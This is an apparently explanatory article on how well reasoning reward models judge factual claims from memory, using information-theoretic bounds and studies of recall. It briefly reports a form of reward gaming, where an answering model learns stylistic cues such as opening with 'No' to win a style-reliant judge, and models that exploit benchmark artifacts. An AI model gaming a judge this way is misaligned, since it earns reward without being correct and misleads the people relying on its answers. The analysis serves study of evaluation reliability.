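# Reasoning Without Sources: How Well Reward Models Judge Factual Claims from Memory

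## What a reasoning judge does when it checks a fact from memory

A reward model is a program, usually a language model itself, that scores or ranks another language model's answers. Developers use the scores to train the answering model to give higher-scoring answers, or to pick the best of several candidates. They need a reward model because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind ChatGPT, people compare pairs of answers and the reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. It can then judge far more answers than people could read.

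In mathematics and coding, a simple program can often check the result against a known solution, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out. Factual questions also have right answers, but a program can check them only if somebody has already looked the answer up. Otherwise, developers have to ask a language model to assess the answer. This model, called a judge, may have nothing to rely on except what it learned in training.

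### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model takes in text and returns a number. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the usual construction. Developers copy a language model, replace the layers that predict the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train the result on triples of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

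$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged, so a score of 3 has no fixed meaning on its own. In particular, it isn't the probability that the answer is true, a distinction *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes explicitly.

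A generative reward model writes a critique before it gives a score. In the version that *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes, the critique is in ordinary language and a small extraction step reads the score out of it. The paper also mentions a semi-scalar hybrid, which writes a critique and outputs a separate number. A scalar model normally returns the same number on every run, while a generative model can write a different critique each time, and developers can add up the scores.

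Generative judging is now used in large-scale training. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models and uses the model being trained as its own generative judge. The paper reports robust scoring with little human annotation. But the judge and the answerer share the same weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that store what the model has learned), so a judge checking a factual claim from memory is missing any fact the answerer never learned.

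A judge's written critique also may not be the reason for its verdict. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a generative judge with a reward that depended only on its final preference. During training, its accuracy at picking the preferred answer rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, while its accuracy on the individual criteria it had listed fell from 58.62% to 54.28%.

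### One question, two candidate answers

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), published at OpenAI, presents SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One of them is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The IEEE is a professional body for electrical engineers, and the award is named after the creator of the perceptron, an early neural network. That year's IEEE awards booklet (IEEE, 2010) lists the recipient as Michio Sugeno, for work on the theory of fuzzy sets (sets in which membership is a matter of degree) and its applications.

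The technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes a wrong answer to the same question as a sample for grading. The answer names Jürgen Schmidhuber and adds that the award honoured contributions to machine learning, particularly work on long short-term memory networks. Nothing in it looks odd, since Schmidhuber is a prominent neural-network researcher and the award is named after a neural-network pioneer.

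SimpleQA's grader has an easy task because its prompt includes the reference answer, so grading mostly means comparing two names. Wei and colleagues read 300 completions that the grader had marked and disagreed with two of the marks. A grader with no reference answer, search tool or document has to make an ungrounded judgment, which relies on its parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it can draw from its weights alone.

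A scalar model scores each answer to the question separately. It might give the Sugeno answer (A) 1.2 and the Schmidhuber answer (B) 1.9 (both numbers are invented for illustration). The difference of 0.7 translates into a 67% predicted preference for B. The output doesn't show where that difference came from. It could reflect some trace of an awards list in the weights, or merely that B is longer and gives a reason.

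A generative judge can take the answers one at a time or together. In single-answer, or pointwise, judging, it sees one candidate. With a typical prompt, which *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) reproduces, the judge writes a short explanation and then a score from 1 to 10. In another format, which *RMGAP* (2026) lists, the judge is asked whether the response is good, and its probability of answering "YES" becomes the score. Shown only answer B, a judge might write that the award honours work on neural networks, that Schmidhuber's work on memory networks was influential, and that the answer therefore deserves an 8. These premises are reasonable but irrelevant to who won in 2010.

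In pairwise judging, the judge sees both candidate answers and chooses one. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) prints the full prompt for its family of reasoning reward models. The judge first classifies the task as "reasoning", which includes tasks that require domain knowledge, or "chat", which includes factual conversation. The award question could plausibly be classified as either.

If the question is classified as "reasoning", the judge must solve it, write down its solution, and compare both candidates with that solution before ending on a letter, A or B. This is sensible for an algebra problem, because the judge can work out the answer. For the award question, it can only try to remember who won. If it writes "Schmidhuber" instead of the correct answer, "Sugeno", it will compare the candidates with a false reference answer that B matches perfectly.

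If the question is classified as "chat", the judge writes a rubric (a weighted list of criteria) and compares the candidates on each criterion. The rubric will presumably include accuracy, but the judge can't learn from it which name is accurate.

Swapping the order of two answers can change a pairwise judge's verdict. According to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the usual remedy is to run the judge twice, with the order swapped the second time, and call a tie if the verdicts disagree. This catches a judge that favours whichever answer comes first, but not one that wrongly favours Schmidhuber in both positions.

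### Correct, faithful, derivable

"Is this answer right?" can mean at least three things, and a judge needs different materials for each.

An answer is factually correct if it matches the world, and faithful if it matches a supplied document. Sugeno received the award and Schmidhuber didn't, regardless of what any document contains. One of the *DeepSeek-R1* samples supplies a report of an American football game and asks how many yards the quarterback Philip Rivers passed; the report gives 231. A judge can check that answer by reading the report, even without prior information about Rivers. If a supplied document wrongly named Schmidhuber as the 2010 winner, answer B would be faithful to it but still false.

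Benchmark names don't help distinguish factuality from faithfulness to a supplied text. The technical report *Thomson* (2026) lists SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up SimpleQA that tests recall with no tools or context, next to FACTS Grounding, which tests whether long answers stay within a supplied text of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The metric for FACTS Grounding is called a "factuality score", but it measures faithfulness in the sense used here.

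Derivable correctness means that the answer follows from the information in the question. Another *DeepSeek-R1* sample, a competition problem, defines a number as "b-eautiful" if it has two digits in base $b$ and those digits add up to its square root. The sample includes the claim that 81 is 13-eautiful. A judge that has never seen the word can check this, because 81 is written as 63 in base 13 ($6 \times 13 + 3 = 81$) and $6 + 3 = 9 = \sqrt{81}$.

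Of the three, only derivable correctness can be checked by reasoning alone, because the definitions and the question supply every premise the judge needs. To check faithfulness, the judge also needs the document. To check a fact like the award, it needs a premise about the world, which it must have stored if the question doesn't contain it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) models the hardest cases as "arbitrary facts", for which every candidate answer is equally likely to be right given the question alone. A judge with no stored trace of such a fact can't learn anything about it by reasoning longer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Is Not Free* that reasoning helped judges most in mathematics and coding, and little or not at all on knowledge, which fits this distinction.

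A judge can check many factual claims partly by reasoning. For example, it can reject a winner who died before the award existed, or a date that contradicts another date in the same answer. But it still has to remember one fact to rule out another.

### What the judge has stored

A lot therefore depends on what is in the weights, but "the model knows it" is too coarse a description. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguish between storing a fact and being able to recall it. To test storage, they give a model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, then have it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable responses are right on either task. To test knowledge, they ask four questions without the passage, two in each direction ("who won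 this award?" and "which award did this person win?"), and the model must pass all four. The storage test always runs without written reasoning, because otherwise the model could infer the fact by luck and appear to have remembered it.

For a given judge, a fact can be in one of three states. It is recalled at once if the judge can produce it with no preparatory text, as when it answers "Sugeno" to a question about the 2010 award. It is stored but unrecalled if the weights encode it but the judge fails to produce or use it when asked directly. Such a judge might correctly complete a printed list of the 2010 winners but fail to answer the question on its own. Calderon and colleagues further divide stored but unrecalled facts by whether reasoning recovers them. A fact is absent if the weights carry almost no information about it.

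Which state applies depends on both the judge and the fact. A large model may immediately recall a fact that a small model lacks.

A model sometimes fails the storage test but answers correctly after reasoning, either by combining other facts or by making an educated guess. From the outside, this looks like knowledge, but Calderon and colleagues treat it as less reliable, and the award example shows why. A judge might reason that Sugeno won because the prize covers fuzzy systems and he is a leading figure in that field. The same reasoning leads to Schmidhuber if the judge starts from neural networks instead.

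These states may not carry over directly to judges, because the tests that define them measure how well a model answers questions, while a judge also sees a candidate answer. Seeing "Michio Sugeno" might help the judge recall a fact that the question alone didn't bring back. Seeing "Jürgen Schmidhuber" with a fluent explanation might instead mislead it. Success at answering is therefore evidence about what a judge has to work with, but it doesn't measure how well the judge judges.

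### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge that accepts or rejects single answers can go wrong in two ways. It can accept a wrong answer (Schmidhuber) or reject a correct one (Sugeno). The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Here are invented counts for a judge that has seen 200 answers:

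| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is 40% (40/100), the false rejection rate is 10% (10/100), and overall accuracy is 75% (150/200). A stricter judge that accepted 65 of the correct answers and 15 of the wrong ones would have the same accuracy, but its false acceptance rate would be 15% and its false rejection rate 35%.

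The difference matters most when the answering model is usually wrong, as it may well be on obscure facts. Suppose only 20 of every 100 answers are correct. The lenient judge in the table accepts 18 of those 20 and 32 of the 80 wrong ones, so only 36% of the answers it accepts are correct. The stricter judge accepts 13 correct answers and 12 wrong ones. If accepted answers are rewarded in training, the lenient judge rewards more wrong answers than correct ones.

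A 1-to-10 score needs a cut-off for acceptance, and raising the cut-off means accepting fewer wrong answers but rejecting more correct ones. Pairwise judging doesn't separate these errors, because when one candidate is right and the other wrong, choosing the wrong one both accepts a wrong answer and rejects a correct one. When both candidates are wrong, a judge that must answer A or B has to pick a wrong answer.

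None of this shows when written reasoning lowers these error rates for a judge with no search tool, document or reference answer, and when it only makes a false claim look verified.

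## Why reasoning cannot supply a fact the judge never learned

A judge that never learned who won the 2010 Rosenblatt Award can still reason at length about the question. Zhao, Hooi and Ng argue in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* that this reasoning can't make the conclusion any more reliable. Their argument is about models that answer questions, 14 of which they tested, but it needs only small changes to cover judges.

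A model without tools reasons only from its weights and its prompt, and processing that material can't add information about the truth. For some facts, the weights hold almost no information, so extra reasoning has nothing to work with. It is harder to determine how much each step of this argument still allows a judge to do.

### What the theorem rules out

Test-time scaling means using more computation on a question after training, usually by letting the model write a longer chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its final output). Zhao, Hooi and Ng call it compute-only when the procedure can consult only the trained model. The procedure queries the model $k$ times, choosing each new query based on everything so far, and then works out a final answer from the question and the transcript.

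The definition covers both a single long chain of thought and self-consistency, which samples many chains and takes the majority answer. The procedure may also read the probabilities the model assigns to each candidate. A generative judge fits the definition whether it writes one critique or thirty. If it writes "the IEEE's list for 2010 names Schmidhuber", it has sampled that sentence from its weights without consulting any list.

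The limit on such procedures is a limit on information, measured in bits. The entropy $H(A)$ of an unknown answer $A$ measures how uncertain it is: 1 bit for a fair coin, and $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits for 100 equally likely names. The mutual information between $A$ and something else, $B$, is the average drop in entropy from learning $B$:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

A fact and a set of weights are both fixed, so one way to make sense of the information between them is to imagine other histories in which somebody else won the award, and the same training procedure ran on the text each history produced. The weights carry information about the winner if they would tend to come out differently depending on who won. If nothing bearing on the 2010 award reached the training text, the weights would come out the same whoever won, and the mutual information is zero.

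Let $c$ be the prompt, $\hat p$ the trained model, $T_k$ the transcript and $\hat R$ the final answer. Theorem 1 of the paper is

$$I(A;\hat R \mid c) \le I(A;T_k \mid c) \le I(A;\hat p \mid c)$$

Both steps use the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. If $A$ influences $C$ only through $B$, then $C$ can't carry more information about $A$ than $B$ does. Most of the proof shows that the truth influences the transcript only through the model. In each round, the procedure picks a query based on the history so far, which doesn't include the true answer. The model then samples a response from a distribution that depends only on its weights and the query. Random sampling adds no information about the truth, because the random numbers are independent of who won.

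*Probe Before You Preach* (2026), a paper on diagnosing the misconceptions behind school pupils' algebra answers, proves a closely related theorem. If a fixed model writes a chain of thought from its inputs and independent randomness, the chain adds no information about the pupil's misconception beyond what those inputs contain. The paper cautions that this result doesn't imply that reasoning makes a model overconfident, which is an empirical question.

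### Facts with no pattern behind them

A ceiling on information matters only when it is low, so Zhao, Hooi and Ng look for such cases using the idea of arbitrary facts from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Under that definition, every candidate answer is equally likely and every question is independent of the others, so knowing everyone else's birthday doesn't help predict yours. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already contrasted arbitrary facts with systematic ones such as arithmetic.

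Birthdays are the standard example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

They also estimate how often a model will meet facts like this, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact is one the sample missed. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This applies to a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often it is right. A model can avoid the errors by declining to answer, but a judge often doesn't have that option.

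Fano's inequality, from the 1950s, turns missing information into errors. Let $m$ be the number of equally likely candidates, $P_e$ the error rate, and $I$ the information that the weights hold about the answer, $I(A;\hat p \mid c)$, in bits. The paper's corollary then becomes

$$P_e \ge 1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 m}$$

If there are 100 possible winners and the judge's weights contain no information about which one is right, $I$ is 0 and $\log_2 100$ is 6.64, so the error rate is at least $1 - 1/6.64$, or about 85%. No amount of reasoning can bring the error rate below that bound. With two bits of information, enough to rule out 75 of the 100 names, the bound drops to 55%.

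These bounds are loose, since a blind guess among 100 names is wrong 99% of the time. The looseness comes from simplifications in the proof. The full inequality, combined with Theorem 1, is

$$h(P_e) + P_e \log_2(m-1) \ge H(A \mid c) - I$$

where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. With 100 names and no information, it gives exactly 99%.

Real questions rarely have equally likely answers, so the paper's appendix replaces $\log_2 m$ in the corollary with the entropy of the answer, $H(A \mid c)$. This overstates the minimum error rate. Suppose one candidate has a 50% chance of being right and the other 99 share the rest equally. The entropy is about 4.3 bits, so the appendix's formula gives an error rate of at least 77%, but a model that always names the favourite is wrong only half the time. The full inequality gives a minimum of $(H(A \mid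 c) - I - 1)/\log_2 m$, which is 50% here. The appendix is still right that a model can do well by guessing when one answer is a strong favourite.

### From answers to verdicts

Zhao, Hooi and Ng don't apply their theorem to judges, so the adaptation here is a new derivation from the full inequality.

A judge doesn't have to name the winner. It has to settle whether a given answer is correct, so the unknown has two possible values. The paper's corollary is useless in this case: with $m = 2$ it becomes $P_e \ge -I$, and every error rate is above a negative number. The full inequality still works, because $\log(2-1) = 0$ and the second term disappears. If half the answers are correct, the unknown has 1 bit of entropy, and

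$$h(P_e) \ge 1 - I$$

where $I$ is now the average number of bits that the judge has to go on about whether an answer is correct.

| Information per answer (bits) | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1.3% |

The first tenth of a bit of information can raise a judge's accuracy from one half to about two thirds. The table gives the lowest possible error rates, so a judge that uses its information badly will do worse. The same table applies to pairwise judging when exactly one candidate is right and each is equally likely to be right.

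When most answers are wrong, a judge can have high overall accuracy without any information about which ones are correct. If only 20 answers in 100 are correct, it can reach 80% accuracy by rejecting everything. Its two error rates together reveal the problem. With no information, its verdicts are statistically independent of the truth, so it accepts the same share of wrong answers as of correct ones, and its false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to 100%. Reasoning might make the judge stricter, moving it from 90% false acceptance and 10% false rejection to 30% and 70%, but the two rates still add up to 100%.

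Kalai and colleagues reach the 50% figure through a different argument. They define a yes-or-no task, "Is-It-Valid", in which a classifier sorts an even mix of valid statements and errors. In their examples, "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" is valid and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is an error. A reader cannot tell this from the sentences alone, but can check "There is 1 N in PIANO" by looking at the letters. When facts cannot be learned from the training data, the classifier's error rate can approach one half. They also prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its error rate on this task.

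Judging an answer can take less knowledge than producing one. Suppose ten of 100 plausible winners worked on fuzzy systems, and the judge's weights store only that the 2010 winner was one of those ten. The model would still be wrong nine times out of ten if asked to name the winner, but it could be right every time if asked to choose between Sugeno and Schmidhuber. If the wrong candidate were also a fuzzy-systems researcher, it would have to guess.

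### What the candidate answers give away

The claim that reasoning comes only from the weights and the prompt is true of judges too, but a judge's prompt contains more than a question. It also contains one or more answers, whose author may have known something that the judge doesn't. If $q$ is the question, $X$ the candidate answers, $V$ whether the answer is correct and $\hat V$ the verdict, the ceiling becomes

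$$I(V;\hat V \mid q) \le I(V;\hat p, X \mid q)$$

How much $X$ adds depends on where it came from. If the judge and the answerer share the same weights, as in DeepSeek-V4's training, a candidate answer is another sample from the same model and adds no outside knowledge of the fact. An answerer with different training may have learned about Sugeno and can then supply the right name, but the judge still has to recognize that it is right. If the judge is given answers from five separately trained models and four name Sugeno, the agreement is some evidence, unless the models all learned the same mistake.

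*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a way to catch confident errors. A second model reads the first model's answer, and the method measures how improbable that answer is under the second model. High improbability signals a likely error, even when the first model's output shows no uncertainty.

An answer's wording can also carry information. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses six surface features of an answer, such as length, hedging and whether it opens with a negation, to distinguish true answers from false ones. It is right 68.9% of the time without seeing the question. By the binary formula, an error rate of 31.1% requires at least 0.1 bits per answer, and here all of that information comes from style. TurnTrout (2025) had earlier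 reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden.

Such cues are features of the benchmark more than signs of truth. *Judging by the Cover* also includes 131 test questions whose false answers are written in the style typical of true ones. A classifier built on the small model Llama-3.2-3B and trained on the original TruthfulQA got only 26.7% of these questions right, well below chance. A judge that relies on style also causes a problem in training, because the answering model can learn to open with "No" without learning any facts.

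A judge can also get information from comparing the candidates with each other. The evidence comes from multiple-choice question answering, which resembles pairwise judging but isn't the same task. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models the answer options without the questions. In 11 of 12 cases, the models did better than always choosing the most common answer letter, and the plausibility of each option on its own didn't fully explain why.

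In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a grade-school science benchmark without seeing the questions. Written reasoning improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The models sometimes used shallow cues, but they also ruled out false options and tried to infer the missing question. On the science benchmark, the questions they inferred matched the original 83% of the time when they answered correctly and 9% of the time when they answered wrongly.

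*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) found a similar effect with the questions visible. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score well above their own free-text scores. Reasoning can therefore help a judge infer more from the candidate answers, even when it doesn't help the judge recall more facts. There is little to infer when the candidates are only two names.

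### False claims that clash with known facts

Arbitrary facts are independent of one another by definition, but most real facts aren't. Suppose an answer claims that Abraham Lincoln congratulated the Wright brothers on their first powered flight. The training text may never mention such a message, even to deny it. A judge that learned that Lincoln died in 1865 and that the flight took place in 1903 can still reject the claim by reasoning from those two facts together.

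Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) tested this kind of inference in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*. To separate reasoning from recall, they first checked that a model knew the relevant dates. The model then labelled statements linking US presidents to events as possible or impossible. Accuracy was above 90% regardless of the number of statements, but it declined when the answer depended on several overlapping timelines.

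Putting events in order was harder. GPT-4.1 always ordered two events correctly, but it got only 45% of five-event lists entirely right and none of the 20-event lists. GPT-5 made no ordering mistakes at any length with medium or high reasoning effort. Here the models already had the dates, and extra reasoning helped combine them.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng treat a benchmark as a mixture of structured questions, whose answers follow from a shared rule, and arbitrary ones. Many factual claims fall between the two.

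This kind of inference helps a judge reject claims more than confirm them, because one contradiction shows that a claim is false, but a claim that contradicts nothing may still be false. For example, the claim that Schmidhuber won passes every such check, because he was alive in 2010 and worked in a relevant field. This reasoning should therefore mainly reduce false acceptances, and mostly those of careless errors.

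### Information that is present but hard to use

The data processing inequality does not account for the effort needed to extract information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepted messages in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An encrypted message carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted version, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is nearly useless to any real reader.

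Their alternative measure depends on who is doing the predicting. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of prediction methods available to an observer, and let $H_{\mathcal V}$ be the lowest average prediction loss that any of those methods achieves. The usable information that $X$ provides about $Y$ is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the observer sees nothing. If $\mathcal V$ includes every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ is limited, computation can increase it: decrypting a message takes its usable information from almost zero to something substantial. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains why this doesn't contradict the data processing inequality. The processing creates no new information, and only makes the existing information easier to use.

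Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) take the objection further in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. AlphaZero learned superhuman play from the rules of its games, without human data, and mathematicians derive new results from axioms. By classical measures of information, neither process adds anything meaningful, which Finzi and colleagues take as a sign that those measures miss something. They propose measuring how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, an amount that computation can increase.

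The objection is sound for anything that follows from what the model already has. The definition fully determines whether 81 is 13-eautiful, so there is no uncertainty in the information-theoretic sense, and the theorem sets no limit on how much reasoning can help. But the winner of the 2010 award doesn't follow from any rule. If the fact is absent from the weights and the candidate responses contain no clues to it, reasoning has nothing to recover it from.

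A fact the model has stored but fails to recall is much more like the encrypted message, because the information is in the weights. Zhao, Hooi and Ng accept that extra computation can help in such cases, and *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that it helps even on simple factual questions that need no step-by-step deduction.

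## How reasoning helps a judge recall facts it has stored

The information ceiling allows reasoning to recover facts that a model has stored, and *Thinking to Recall* provides the most detailed evidence that it does. All of its experiments test models that answer questions, so applying the results to judges requires a separate argument.

### Switching reasoning on and off

To isolate the effect of reasoning, *Thinking to Recall* uses three hybrid models: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. Depending on a setting, they can either answer directly or write out reasoning first. Each model has the same weights in both modes, and therefore the same stored facts. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one wouldn't isolate the effect, because the two usually differ in other ways as well.

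Without search, each model answered the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" The researchers kept four templates, which ask for a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label, a book's author and a person's spouse. Each has so many possible answers that guessing rarely works.

For each question, the researchers sampled 100 answers in each mode. They then estimated pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the standard estimate is

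$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With 3 correct answers in 100, pass@1 is 3%, pass@10 is about 27% and pass@100 is 100%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large $k$ shows whether the model can reach the right answer at all.

Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both datasets, and the gap often widened as $k$ grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of $k$. The gap didn't close within 100 attempts, which suggests that reasoning brings up some answers the model would almost never give without it. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers a little more likely, the gap should close once the model has enough attempts.

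Most of the improvement from reasoning must have come from questions that ask for a single fact, so it can't be explained by reasoning breaking complicated questions into steps. In SimpleQA Verified, 903 questions are of this simple kind, and the gain was no larger on questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning, though there are too few of these to rule out a modest difference.

### Extra computation

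A language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. If it has to answer immediately, it can do only one pass of computation before the first word of the answer. If it writes other text first, it makes more passes, and later passes can use the results of earlier ones. Reasoning might therefore help even if the words themselves were useless.

To test this, *Thinking to Recall* replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and then had the model answer. With reasoning off, the model had been right on 20.6% of SimpleQA Verified and 45.7% of EntityQuestions. With the filler, it reached 26.2% and 55.4%.

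The length of the filler made a difference. In reasoning mode, the model did worse when the filler phrase appeared only once than when it was repeated. The researchers ran this single-phrase control to test whether the model answers better in reasoning mode simply because it had more training in that mode.

One question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning on, although its reasoning only restated the question and planned a search it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 with repeated filler, but gave a wrong answer with a single "Let me think."

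With real reasoning, the model's accuracy was 27.9% and 56.9%, measured on slightly smaller sets of the same questions. By that rough comparison, filler produces at least three quarters of the gain in single-answer accuracy. But filler never matched real reasoning across the whole range of $k$, so what the model writes may matter most for answers it rarely finds.

On SimpleQA Verified, pass@k improved as filler lengthened the input to 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

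### Related facts as cues

When Gemini-2.5-Flash was asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, it answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right answer, Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. *Thinking to Recall* calls this factual priming, where writing down related facts makes the missing one easier to retrieve. The idea comes from research on human memory, which found that thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to recall.

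The list of kings might have helped because it was long or because it contained the answer. To rule out both possibilities, the researchers had another model extract the facts from each reasoning trace (the text written before the answer). They then removed anything already in the question and any statement that revealed the correct answer or the original model's own final answer. For the Nepal question, this left the first nine kings. With reasoning off, the original model named Birendra when its prompt included that list, but named the seventh king when the prompt instead included meaningless text of similar length.

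On both datasets, fact lists beat filler of the same length, whether the researchers added them to the prompt with reasoning off or used them to replace the reasoning. On EntityQuestions, a short list in place of the reasoning did as well as the full reasoning. The filter let through facts that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question, and these could have served as hints. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the gain shrank, but the lists still beat filler.

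Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained a model to supply such cues. The model receives a question and up to ten related facts taken from documents, none of which contains the answer. It adds further facts from memory, and a separate model with fixed weights answers from the combined list. The first model gets a reward when that answer is right. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on three sets of multi-step questions rose from 24.4% to 31.3%. The documents supply some of the cues, so this isn't pure recall. But when Ying and colleagues had a language model assess the added facts, it rated over 80% of them as useful knowledge that didn't follow from the supplied ones.

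### When the cues are false

A model that writes its own cues can get them wrong. *Thinking to Recall* used Gemini-2.5-Flash, this time with a search tool, to check the facts in hundreds of thousands of traces, and counted a trace as clean if all its facts were correct.

| | Clean traces ending in a correct answer | Traces with a false fact ending in a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
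| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Part of this gap must come from difficulty, since obscure questions make both false facts in the reasoning and wrong final answers more likely. The researchers therefore compared traces within each question, using only questions with at least ten traces of each kind. For each question, they plotted the success rate of traces with false facts against that of traces without them. If false facts made no difference, the points should fall around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

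If those lines pass close to zero, then on questions that clean traces get right half the time, traces containing a false fact are right about 42% or 43% of the time. That drop is much smaller than the pooled figures suggest. The true drop may be smaller still, because a success rate based on as few as ten traces is imprecise, and random error in the horizontal variable flattens a fitted line. The researchers also did not plant false facts to test their effect, so a false fact may be a sign that an attempt is going badly rather than the reason it fails.

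They also estimated that keeping only traces that stated at least one fact would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Keeping only traces whose facts were all correct would raise it to 31.3% and 59.8%, respectively. A judge working from memory could apply the first rule, but the second requires a search tool to check the facts.

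### Training a model to recall

Reinforcement learning can also improve recall. The model samples several answers to a question, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer without written reasoning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. Across the three models and three of the datasets, the average relative gain was about 27%.

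Yang and colleagues removed any test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so the models couldn't have learned the tested facts during this training. To see where the gains came from, they sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among questions that a model originally got wrong, training corrected the answers to about 52% of those where 9 to 16 of the 128 samples were correct, and about 84% of those where at least 65 were. Where no samples were correct, training still corrected between 6% and 13%.

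After training, the models did as well in one or two attempts as they had in 16 or 32 before, but by 256 attempts the advantage had mostly disappeared. Training had mainly helped the models reach answers in fewer attempts that they could already reach with more. On SimpleQA, where the untrained models were right only about 4% or 5% of the time, training produced no meaningful gain.

Some of the improvement in studies like this can come from the model learning how a dataset phrases its answers. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, and the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by 27.1 percentage points. The share rose by 9.9 points on a more lenient measure that first extracts the answer from the model's output. Yang and colleagues used a language model to grade meaning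 instead of wording, which should reduce this problem.

*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) provides a sharper test. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on facts whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large collection of text, which suggests that the model had never seen them. They then tested it on facts that were common in that text but that the model had failed to recall in three attempts. The two sets covered different kinds of relation, so that learning about birthplaces, for example, couldn't help with other birthplaces. Recall of the test facts rose from 0% to 10.1%. Luck could produce some of this gain, since the test facts were chosen because the model had missed them. But ordinary supervised training on the same data raised recall to only 0.96%, so luck probably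 explains little of it.

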